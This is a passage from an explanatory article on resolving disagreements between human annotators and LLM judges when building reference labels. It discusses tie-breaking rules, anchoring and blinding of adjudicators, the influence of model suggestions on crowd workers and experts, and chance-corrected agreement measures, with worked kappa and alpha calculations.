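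The mistake affects which model ranks higher. GPT leads by 0.3 points in the published estimates, but Gemini leads by about 3 in the recalculated ones. Neither result is firmly established, because the first 100 conflicts in a file aren't a random sample of all 242.

### A third person

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a third researcher settled every disagreement between two annotators using their sheets and the source documents, without seeing the reference answers. A program had generated those answers for a set of invented applications, each with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a record from the distribution company. The annotators checked the answers by labelling the applications themselves, recording the correct decision, the stage at which the application was blocked and the exact clauses responsible. The researchers had planned for the annotators to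 discuss their differences before the third researcher decided, but dropped the meeting to save time.

The third researcher's influence depends on how often the first two annotators agree. They gave the same decision in 80% of the cases they shared but named the same set of clauses in only 15%. The third researcher therefore settled the clauses in the other 85%, so the human check on that part of the program's answers rests largely on one person's reading. That person had also led the work that produced the first-pass labels, so hiding the answer key could only partly keep them from reading the rules the way they were used to.

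*JEV-as-a-Judge* used a model to help choose which items went to an adjudicator. One researcher labelled all 183 items without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. The protocol called for a second human to do the same, but Claude Fable 5.1 took that role. Another researcher decided the 39 items on which the first researcher and Claude differed. Humans chose every final label, but the other 144 labels came from the first researcher alone, because Claude had given the same answer. If both had misread an item in the same way, nobody reviewed it again.

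A third person can also reject both answers. In *Peerify* (2026), two models judged whether the source material supported claims from peer reviews, with intermediate labels such as "partially supported". When the models differed, a human saw both labels in random order without the models' names and could choose either or assign a new one. The human chose GPT-5 Mini's label about 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 41%. In the remaining tenth of cases, the human assigned a new label, which a vote between the two models could not have produced.

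*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) measured this limit on a task with more complicated labels, where annotators pick out an opinion and several details about it. Voting on whole labels can only select one that an annotator proposed, while voting on each detail can recombine the proposals. The study's adjudicator was a model that reread the text. On the harder of two versions of the task, 33% of its labels contained something no annotator had proposed. Rereading therefore lets an adjudicator go beyond the proposals, although a new label can be wrong. This advantage disappears when there are only two possible labels, as in QAGS-C, because there is nothing new to propose.

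### Leaving a case open

Adjudicators sometimes have good reason not to choose between the options. An *indecisive label* is a final decision that both options are acceptable, that neither is, or that the adjudicator can't determine the answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* allowed all three. Most of its items involved choosing the better of two responses, and 36 of the 183 final labels were indecisive.

Researchers still need a rule for scoring models on these items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* kept the benchmark's label when calculating corrected accuracy, and counted the items as draws when comparing its two judges on adjudicated labels. Keeping the benchmark's label can penalize a judge for choosing an acceptable response. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, both judges contradicted the benchmark on 15 items, and the human decision was indecisive on 10 of them. For six of these 10, the decision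 was that both responses were acceptable, but corrected accuracy still counts the judges as wrong.

Another option is to remove cases on which adjudicators disagree. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They sent 834 passages to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts judged each passage, then read the comments from anyone who had reported an error and could revise their judgement. A separate group of fact checkers looked for published evidence. When two medical experts or two fact checkers disagreed about a passage, Cecil and Freedman left it out of the reference labels.

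But most passages had only one adjudicator of each kind, so disagreements between adjudicators of the same kind couldn't be detected. Medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 passages that two of them reviewed (19%), and fact checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). If the other passages were equally difficult, a second medical expert would have disputed about 140 of the remaining 720 labels, and a second fact checker about 205 of the remaining 631. The labels they would have disputed stayed in the reference set because nobody else had reviewed them.

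The rules can score the same answer in opposite ways. This can happen when a summary's original label is "consistent", both models label it inconsistent, and two adjudicators still disagree after a discussion.

| Rule | Final label | How the models score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-label vote | Inconsistent | Both right |
| Keep the original label | Consistent | Both wrong |
| Third person decides | That person's choice | Both right or both wrong |
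| Remove the case | None | Not scored |
| Accept either label | Both | Both right |

Removing cases that adjudicators leave unresolved makes a benchmark easier if models tend to fail where people disagree. Accepting either label gives a model credit on those cases whatever it answers. It is probably safest to report how many cases stayed unresolved and how the scores change under more than one rule for handling them.

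### Why some disagreements survive discussion

A much larger medical study, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), recorded what happened in thousands of disagreements. The researchers recruited 36 experts who classify sleep recordings by assigning each 30-second window to one of five categories: wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep and three other sleep stages. The experts worked in twelve panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's recording.

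The procedure grew out of earlier trials. When three experts met in person, they joked about each other's grading styles, and the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert sometimes swayed the others. A video call had similar problems. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore had the experts argue in writing online, under pseudonyms.

Each expert first classified the whole recording alone. Then the three took turns, one per round, reviewing every window on which they disagreed. The reviewing expert could see the others' current labels and any reasons from earlier rounds. To submit a label, the expert had to cite at least one of 36 rules drawn from the field's guidelines and state how far the recording met its conditions. A case was resolved once all three labels matched.

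The panels began with disagreements on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). After three rounds they had resolved 2,876 of these, leaving 1,667 (37%) unresolved. Full agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all windows.

Some of the remaining disagreements may come from the schedule. The first expert reviewed the cases before the other two had written any reasons, and never got a turn to respond to them. The first two experts' labels were fixed by the last round, so if they differed, the third couldn't resolve the case whatever the arguments were. A fourth and fifth round might well have resolved more cases, or just led the minority to give in.

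Schaekermann and colleagues looked for features that predicted which disagreements would stay unresolved. The strongest predictor was a dispute over slow brain waves. When some but not all panel members cited slow waves in their reasons, the odds that the case stayed unresolved were about 170 times higher, with other factors held constant. Disputes over several other patterns in the brain signal also tended to last, while disputes over major body movements usually ended in agreement.

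That huge number partly reflects the outcome it is meant to predict. Slow waves define the deepest sleep stage, so an expert who insists on that stage will cite them, and one who insists on a lighter stage probably won't. To some extent, then, the experts' reasons differ because their labels still differ. The measure is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If experts agree on the rule but keep disagreeing about whether the waves are there, the guidelines need a clearer threshold, and more discussion is unlikely to help.

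The way experts displayed the data mattered too. In the first trial, some disagreements vanished as soon as someone adjusted the display. In the main study, disagreements were more likely to last when only some panel members had switched on a filter that removes certain frequencies. In a roughly similar way, two people adjudicating text may disagree only because one of them has missed the relevant paragraph.

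Disagreements also lasted longer in panels whose members differed in experience or location, but were easier to resolve in panels with mixed credentials. There were thousands of cases but only twelve panels, and each panel reviewed a different patient's recording, so it's hard to separate the effect of a panel's make-up from the difficulty of its recording.

The discussions significantly reduced the overall share of sleep classified as REM, a measure that doctors use. Changes in individual recordings ranged from a fall of 7.5% to a rise of 1.4%. The experts said they trusted the final version more than their own first attempt, though one said that they sometimes still disagreed and other times changed their perspective. There was no independent measurement of the true sleep stage, so the study can't show that the new labels were more accurate.

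The share of disagreements left unresolved isn't comparable with that of Atasoy and colleagues, because three people choosing among five labels have more ways to differ than two people choosing between two. The sleep researchers kept the unresolved cases as a category and studied them, whereas a five-label vote would have given each one a label and hidden the disagreement.

### Models as adjudicators

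Some researchers now have a model decide the final label. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three model judges labeled 249 attempts by AI systems to write engineering software. They chose identical sets of labels for 104 attempts, and another model adjudicated the other 145. It saw the judges' labels and reasons but not the judges' names, and could add a label that all three had missed. The researchers instructed it not to follow the majority or defer to any one judge. It was meant to weigh the judges' reasons, unlike the vote used by Atasoy and colleagues, which only counts opinions.

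A stronger model doesn't necessarily settle a dispute. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes 40 proofs on which three model judges disagreed with a human grader about whether the proof should pass. GPT-5.5 regraded them without seeing the earlier grades. On the 25 proofs that the judges had passed and the human had failed, its verdict matched the human's 15 times and the judges' 10 times. Some disputes were about whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which is a question about the grading standard. Others came from the scale, and the remedy for those is to change it. The human could award 4 or 5 points out of 7, but the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a mostly correct proof with a gap down to a clear fail or up to a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the judges wrongly passed by the human's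 standard, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

When a model does adjudicate, people can check a sample of its decisions. In *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed which of ten abilities a model needs for each of 864 benchmark tasks that involve images. GPT-5.6 Sol decided the 500 tasks on which the two lists differed, and one person checked 71 of them. The person's lists and the adjudicator's had an average overlap score of 0.761, where 1 means identical, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.579.

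Those figures are hard to interpret because the 71 tasks weren't typical. Ye and colleagues deliberately checked more of the strongest disagreements, including all 11 tasks for which the first two models' lists had nothing in common. They checked only 20 of the 328 tasks with moderate disagreement, which made up two-thirds of the adjudicator's work. If the strongest disagreements were the hardest to judge, the adjudicator probably did better on all 500 tasks than on the 71. Weighting the results by group would have given a fairer estimate.

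On the other hand, the check could have made the adjudicator look more accurate than it was. The person assessed each task independently but then reconciled that assessment with the models' lists before giving a final answer, and may have shifted towards the models' answers in doing so. Recording the person's first answer as well as the final one would show how large this effect is.

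## What adjudicators are shown

An adjudicator who has seen a model's answer may agree with it because it is right or just because they saw it, and the final label is the same either way. Nahum and colleagues hid all earlier labels from their experts, while Atasoy and colleagues showed adjudicators the original label and both models' reasons. Atasoy's adjudicators overturned more labels, but the two studies also used different datasets and models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from what the adjudicators saw.

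### Anchoring and blinding

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to a value they saw first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 for numerical estimates, where it happens even if the first value is uninformative. A common explanation is that people start from that value and adjust too little. Labels could have a similar effect. An adjudicator who sees the label "inconsistent" may look for a reason to reject it, find none in the first minute and accept it, even though they would have called the text consistent if they had seen no label.

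In *blinded adjudication*, the adjudicator sees neither the earlier labels nor who gave them. This prevents anchoring on those labels, but it can also hide useful information. If a colleague points out that a summary contains a date the article never gives, the adjudicator can check the article and change the label for a good reason. A shift towards a model's answer can be justified in the same way, but it's a problem if adjudicators would have shifted just as readily towards a wrong answer.

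Model adjudicators can also be swayed by seeing earlier judgments. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight model judges gave reliably lower scores when their prompts included details of an earlier evaluation, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

### Suggestions and crowd workers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers to measure how much suggestions change people's labels. The main task was to tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers could choose several of the 20 tags for a quote, or none. The "Employers" tag, for example, was for speakers whose workplace influenced their health decisions. Five workers tagged each quote.

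A control group saw no suggestions, and three other groups saw GPT-4's tags. One group saw the tags as a line of text under the quote, another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw a form with the suggested options already highlighted. The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | With suggestions |
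| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The 38% comes from the group with highlighted options. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels, using a measure called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of the model's tags that the reference labels also contain, with *recall*, the share of the reference tags that the model found:

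F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a model gives a tag to 12 quotes and workers give it to 10, including 5 that the model tagged. Precision is 5/12, recall is 5/10, and F1 is 0.45. Other workers then see the model's tags before choosing their own. They give the tag to 12 quotes, including 10 that the model tagged. Precision and recall are both 10/12, so F1 rises to 0.83, although the model's output hasn't changed.

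The real scores rose by nearly as much. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its tags as text. Schroeder and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its tags. Seeing the tags also changed the conclusions someone might draw from the conversations. The control group found 4 quotes in which a speaker based health decisions on data, while the group that saw GPT-4's tags as text found 19.

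These results show that suggestions changed the labels, but not that they made them worse. With 20 tags to consider for every quote, people surely overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. The workers seem to have kept paying attention, since they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. They also spent at least as much time per quote, although some of that time went to rating the suggestions.

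Comparing the workers who saw GPT-4's tags with those who saw Llama's would help show whether the suggestions helped people find the right tags or people just followed them. If the suggestions helped, the two groups should have ended up with similar labels. If people just followed them, the groups should differ about as much as the two models do. The average scores fit either explanation, because a single set of correct tags could match each model with an F1 of 0.79 while the models match each other at 0.62.

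The workers weren't experts, and the task was subjective, with low to medium agreement even before anyone saw a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. Adjudicators who check a summary against an article have a more objective basis for their decisions, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to them.

### Suggestions and experts

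Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics displayed. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4.

| Transcript | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
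| 5 | 0.37 (expert 2) | 0.84 (expert 4) |
| 6 | 0.50 (expert 1) | 0.62 (expert 3) |
| 7 | 0.29 (expert 4) | 0.71 (expert 2) |
| 8 | 0.60 (expert 3) | 0.69 (expert 1) |

Average agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72. It changed a great deal for experts 2 and 4 but hardly at all for expert 3. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but their test treats each paragraph as an observation, and only four experts took part. The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can influence experts, but it gives only a weak indication of how much they usually do.

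The experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. (These averages exclude expert 4, who was interrupted repeatedly.) Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. As with the crowd workers, though, some of the extra agreement could come from topics that experts had missed when working alone.

The drawbacks of suggestions are clearer in an earlier stage of the study, when the same experts used a different set of transcripts to decide on the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly merged or deleted entries and ended up with 12, while the two who worked without it produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including 5 that GPT-4 had missed completely, such as policing and surveillance. The experts who had worked without suggestions considered these topics important, even though little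 of the text was about them. Suggestions can help people notice the topics a model found, but may discourage them from looking for others.

### An independent reader

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, come closer to finding out whether the model was right. TREC is a yearly conference where research groups test their search systems on the same questions. In this track, 45 submitted systems found documents and wrote answers that cited them. Human assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether a cited passage gave full support, partial support or no support to the sentence that cited it.

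For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases. For 14 other topics, they could see GPT-4o's label, and agreement rose to 72%. Because the topics differed, some of the increase may come from easier material. GPT-4o's mix of labels was similar in the two sets, which is mildly reassuring, but that mix is a poor measure of difficulty.

The published percentages also reveal where the increase happened.

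| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, label displayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| Full support | 66% | 76% |

Agreement grew most for partial support, the vaguest of the three categories. Anchoring could explain this, because people have less reason to reject a label when the boundaries are unclear. But two careful readers working alone would also differ most often on this category, so agreement had more room to grow.

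Thakur and colleagues then randomly chose 15 conflicts per topic, and another person judged 537 of them from scratch. On the topics where the first assessors had also worked from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31%. On the topics where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases, the independent judge chose a third label.

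The independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, and couldn't have anchored on GPT-4o's labels because the judge hadn't seen them. This partly answers the objection about anchoring. Some of the assessors' mistakes were plain oversights. For example, one answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 during their romance, and the cited passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". The assessor's label was "no support", while GPT-4o's was "full support".

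The independent judge was only one person and was lenient, finding full support in half of the conflicts. The first assessors had found no support in 47% of them. GPT-4o was generally more lenient than the assessors, so a lenient judge would agree with it more often regardless of who was right. The result also doesn't show why the assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels agreed with them.

A rough calculation can help with that last question. Assuming the two sets of topics were equally difficult and the 537 conflicts were typical, multiplying the independent judge's percentages by the share of all cases in conflict gives the following estimates.

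| Conflicts, as a share of all cases | From scratch | Label displayed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge sides with GPT-4o | 22.4% | 14.5% | −7.9 |
| Judge sides with the assessor | 13.6% | 10.3% | −3.3 |
| Judge sides with neither | 7.9% | 3.1% | −4.9 |
| All conflicts | 44.0% | 27.9% | −16.1 |

Displaying the label seems to have removed about 16 conflicts per 100 cases. The independent judge would have agreed with GPT-4o in about 8 of these and with the assessor in about 3. In the other 5, assessors presumably accepted GPT-4o's label when the judge would have rejected both it and their own. By the judge's standard, then, assessors who saw the label corrected more mistakes than they picked up, though this estimate depends heavily on both assumptions and on one person's reading.

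### Hiding all the labels

Full blinding gives the clearest evidence about whether the model is right, because adjudicators who haven't seen its label can't be swayed by it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, ranks reviewing a sample of the judge's outputs afterwards below using reference labels from experts, which it calls the strongest way to validate a judge because they are independent of it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), for example, two clinically trained annotators coded 60 emotional-support responses without seeing the models' labels.

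Hiding the model's labels from adjudicators slows the work. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 short Polish texts. Their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. This is some evidence that anchoring can be small. But the annotators did the blind round second, after seeing the model's labels for 40 texts, and may have learned to label as it did.

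Blinding can also let oversights through, because a second person working blind could easily miss the same things as the first. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the language-learning company Duolingo uses to match sentences to characters who could plausibly say them, such as a parent or a vegetarian. When annotators originally gave a sentence one of these labels, they were nearly always right, judged by the later, revised labels. But for most labels, they missed many of the sentences that should have had it, often about half. One of these was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a model correctly labelled as something a vegetarian would say. Ordinary annotators probably miss fewer, since the sample deliberately contained many conflicts and the guidelines had changed since the first round.

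At the other extreme, the adjudicator sees everything and only has to approve the judge's score. In *RobustMAD* (2026), five experts read GPT-5's score and explanation for answers to 370 questions, along with the correct answers, and marked whether they agreed. The researchers knew that blind scoring would reduce anchoring but considered it too laborious, because it would have required five related scores for every answer. To limit anchoring, they chose experts who hadn't worked on the questions or reference answers. This keeps the experts from defending their own earlier work, but they could still anchor on GPT-5's score, so the approval rate doesn't show how often they would have given that score themselves.

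A cheaper compromise would be to keep the approval procedure for most answers and have experts score a random subset blind. If they approve 90% of the judge's scores when they see them but give a similar score only 70% of the time when they work blind, the approval rate overstates how often they agree with the judge.

### Hiding only the source

Researchers can also show adjudicators the competing labels in random order without naming their sources, as *Peerify* did. Adjudicators then can't favour the human label out of loyalty or the model's out of trust, and neither source always comes first. They also know what the dispute is about, which saves time on long texts.

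But the adjudicator still sees both labels and may not think of a third. This matters most for tasks like the policy experts' topic list, where the most useful contributions were ones the model hadn't proposed. An explanation in a model's usual polished prose probably also reveals its source, though a bare label doesn't.

A close result can also be hard to interpret. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used GPT-4 to relabel people's descriptions of their problems for biased patterns of thinking, such as jumping to conclusions about the future. GPT-4's labels were consistent across repeated runs, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, while the original annotators had agreed on only about a third of the texts that two of them labelled. Yet experts who compared the two sets of labels had no clear preference and agreed little with each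 other. The two sets might be equally good, or the experts might have been close to guessing. Allowing indecisive labels would help separate these possibilities.

### Giving reasons for both sides

A reason can be more useful than a label because the adjudicator can check it against the source. But reasons become a problem when only one side gives them. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical adjudicators read comments from people who had reported an error, but no argument for leaving the passage alone.

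Arguments for both sides would be especially useful for the ambiguous sentence about the Xiamen plant, because someone who read only the objection might never think of the other meaning.

The disadvantage is that clear mistakes can look debatable. For example, a language model could make a sensible-sounding argument that the reply about Clinton is inconsistent because it leaves out the party's name. The two cases may also differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the label, such as which model wrote them. It would help to have the same writer produce both and to require each argument to quote the source. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives, or the model's confidence, might reduce the influence of a suggestion, but they didn't test this.

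### Deciding before looking

The adjudicator can also record a decision before seeing the other labels or reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this design. In the MT-Bench part of the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two chatbot answers. If someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the screen showed GPT-4's reasoning with the words "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice." The person could then call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their choice, or call it reasonable and change their choice.

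People who had disagreed with GPT-4 found its judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In 41% of cases, then, they accepted the reasoning but kept their own answer, which makes sense for a question of preference. Zheng and colleagues took the result as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 writes persuasive explanations. They never showed an argument against GPT-4's choice to people who had agreed with it, so changes could only increase agreement with GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed about 66% of the time. If people had switched in 34% of the remaining cases, agreement would have risen to about 78%, whether or not the switches were improvements.

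A fairer version would give everyone the best case against their first choice, including those who had agreed with the model. If people abandoned the model's answer as often as they adopted it, this would suggest they are easy to persuade in either direction, not that the model is usually right.

The same study reports a parallel result for model judges. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 tests. It failed 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, with the two answers still in view, and 3 times when it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference. The sample is small, and GPT-4 in 2023 was much worse at maths than current models, but the results suggest that telling a judge to think independently protects against error less than hiding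 the other answers does.

Recent projects use versions of this order with people. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts label independently before any discussion and then reconcile only selected cases. Gao and colleagues showed annotators the model outputs only after they had made their first judgements. A senior expert then reviewed some of the conflicts and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule protects against following the model too readily, but it favours the human label whenever a text is ambiguous. None of these projects randomly assigned experts to different procedures, so they don't show which procedure produces better labels.

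The main advantage of having adjudicators decide before they see the model's reasons is that researchers can see which decisions change afterwards. Suppose an adjudicator sides with the model in 50 of 100 conflicts before seeing its reasons and in 65 afterwards, with every change in the model's favour. Anchoring on those reasons can't explain the first 50 decisions. For the other 15, the adjudicator can quote the passage that justified the change, and a second person can check it. If the passage settles the conflict, as the ages in the Taylor Swift example would, the adjudicator had missed it. If there is no such passage, the first decision should probably stand, or the case should stay open.

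This takes longer than any single-stage review, and people may defend a first choice because they have committed to it. Some may also rush the first stage if they know they will get help later. For most conflicts about factual consistency, it still seems the best of these designs, because it lets adjudicators use evidence they missed while keeping a record of what they decided alone. Researchers should use the first decisions to measure how far adjudicators agree, since people who have all seen the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

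## Measuring agreement between adjudicators

When two adjudicators independently choose the same label for a conflict, a third would probably choose it too. Their agreement is weaker evidence of this if they would often have matched by chance. Chance matches are common on yes-or-no questions, and they can account for most of the agreement in a set of conflicts where one answer dominates.

### Correcting for chance

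*Percent agreement* is the share of texts on which two raters give the same label. Percentages from two studies aren't comparable if one study had more lopsided labels. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. If two raters each assign that category to 95% of items at random, they will both choose it 90.25% of the time and both choose the other category 0.25% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of items without reading any, so a real pair that agrees on 90% has done slightly worse than chance.

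Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement:

κ = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>)

Here A<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and A<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The measures differ mainly in how they calculate A<sub>e</sub>.

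*Cohen's kappa* answers whether two particular raters agree more than their own label frequencies would lead them to. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70 of them. One rater calls 30% of the utterances statements, and the other calls 40% statements. Then

A<sub>e</sub> = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.54

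κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

*Fleiss's kappa* measures the same thing for a group of interchangeable raters. It works with any number of raters, as long as every text has the same number of labels. Each text's score is the share of rater pairs that agree, and A<sub>o</sub> is the average score over all texts. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the text scores 1/3. A<sub>e</sub> is the sum of the squared shares of each label when all raters' labels are pooled. In the utterance example, the pooled shares are 35% and 65%, so A<sub>e</sub> is 0.545 and kappa is 0.34.

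*Krippendorff's alpha* works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives versions for texts with different numbers of labels, and for scores where a 1 against a 5 should count as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. With two raters, two labels and nothing missing, alpha is Fleiss's kappa with a small correction for sample size. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, equates it with Cohen's kappa in this case, but alpha pools the raters' labels and Cohen's kappa doesn't.)

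### How the medical adjudicators worked

Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbots' medical answers shows how much percent agreement and alpha can differ. They collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had prompted the chatbot to introduce a factual error in 140 of these answers.

Twenty first-pass annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, checked the answers passage by passage. A passage counted as containing an error if the annotator found a false statement in it or thought it conveyed the wrong level of certainty, risk or urgency. GPT-5 then judged the passages that all the annotators thought contained a claim. It was told in its prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

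Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudication for these reasons:

| Reason | Passages |
| --- | --- |
| The annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| Nobody found an error, although the prompt had asked for one | 35 |
| The annotators reported an error and GPT-5 didn't | 8 |

Each passage went to at least one medical expert and at least one fact checker. The 21 medical experts, all general practitioners, answered from what they already knew, in three steps:

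1. They decided whether the passage contained false information that would hinder the patient, false information too minor to matter, or none. They could also say that they couldn't tell without research.
2. They read and categorised the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 about possible errors.
3. If they had found no error or had wanted to do research, they judged the passage again, "assuming the comments are correct".

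The third step can add reported errors but not remove them, because the form didn't ask experts who had already reported an error to reconsider, although they could go back and change an answer. The experts who were asked to reconsider had to assume the comments were true. Experts reported an error in 65% of their first judgements and 85% of their final ones. In 12% of cases, they had wanted to do research before deciding, and they reported an error in nearly all of these after reading the comments.

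The 156 fact checkers also started with a first impression, but then looked for published evidence and checked both the passage and the comments against it.

### From 81% agreement to an alpha of 0.05

Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the passages. In 90 cases both reported an error, in 2 neither did, and in 22 they disagreed. They therefore agreed on 92 of 114 passages, or 81%. Alpha takes four steps:

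1. **Count the labels.** Two labels for each of 114 passages make 228. The 90 agreed errors supply 180 "error" labels and the 22 disagreements supply another 22, for a total of 202. The other 26 labels are "no error".
2. **Find the observed disagreement.** This is 22/114, or 0.193.
3. **Find the expected disagreement.** If someone draws two of the 228 labels at random, the probability that they differ is 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227), or 0.203.
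4. **Combine them.** Alpha is 1 − 0.193/0.203, or 0.05.

The experts did barely better than if someone had shuffled their labels among the passages:

| Outcome | Observed | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both report an error | 90 | 89.4 |
| Neither reports an error | 2 | 1.4 |
| They disagree | 22 | 23.1 |

When one expert found no error, the other agreed only 15% of the time (4 of the 26 "no error" labels were in matched pairs). That is close to the 11% of all labels that were "no error", so one expert's "no error" label was very little help in predicting the other's label.

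This happens because one label is rare. Suppose the experts had still disagreed on 22 passages but had agreed on 46 errors and 46 passes. Percent agreement would still be 81%, but alpha would be 0.62. In *The Culture Within* (2026), where the labels were nearly even, human annotators and a model judge agreed 85.7% of the time. The humans accepted 59% of responses and the model 49%, so they would agree only about 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was 0.72.

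The two measures can rank groups differently. In the table below, the fact checkers' alpha is calculated from their published counts, and the unit counted for the first pass is a pair of annotators judging the same passage.

| Group | Both report an error | Neither does | Disagree | Percent agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-pass annotators | 313 | 10,859 | 2,045 | 85% | 0.15 |
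| Medical experts | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Fact checkers | 118 | 19 | 66 | 67% | 0.15 |

The fact checkers disagreed far more often than the medical experts but had a higher alpha, because they used the two labels more evenly. The first-pass annotators had the highest percent agreement, mostly because they rarely reported errors.

The experts' third step may also have affected both figures. It changed many "no error" and "needs research" answers to reports of an error, and it gave both experts the same comments to read. If two people each report errors in a random 65% of passages, they agree on about 55% of passages. If they each report errors in 85%, they agree on about 75%. So the comments could have raised percent agreement without making the experts any better at telling good passages from bad ones.

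### What a pool of conflicts does to the number

Apart from the 35 passages in which the chatbot was supposed to have made an error, the adjudicators saw no passages that the annotators and GPT-5 had all found acceptable. The omitted passages are probably the easiest to agree on, and they would have added many "no error" labels.

Suppose each pair of experts had also reviewed 114 easy passages and found no error in any of them. They would now agree on 206 of 228 passages, or 90%. Their labels would include 202 "error" and 254 "no error", and alpha would rise from 0.05 to 0.80 even though their judgments of the disputed passages hadn't changed. Real experts would surely disagree about a few of the extra passages, so alpha would be below 0.80. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they don't know how well their adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

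Nahum and colleagues measured this kind of effect on real data by calculating Fleiss's kappa for several groups of raters, once on all their texts and once on the conflicts only. Each model formed one group, with its answers to four wordings of the question treated as four raters.

| Raters | All texts | Conflicts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.46 | 0.31 |
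| Llama 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Every group agreed less on the conflicts, so a coefficient computed from adjudicated conflicts probably understates how well the same people would agree on ordinary texts.

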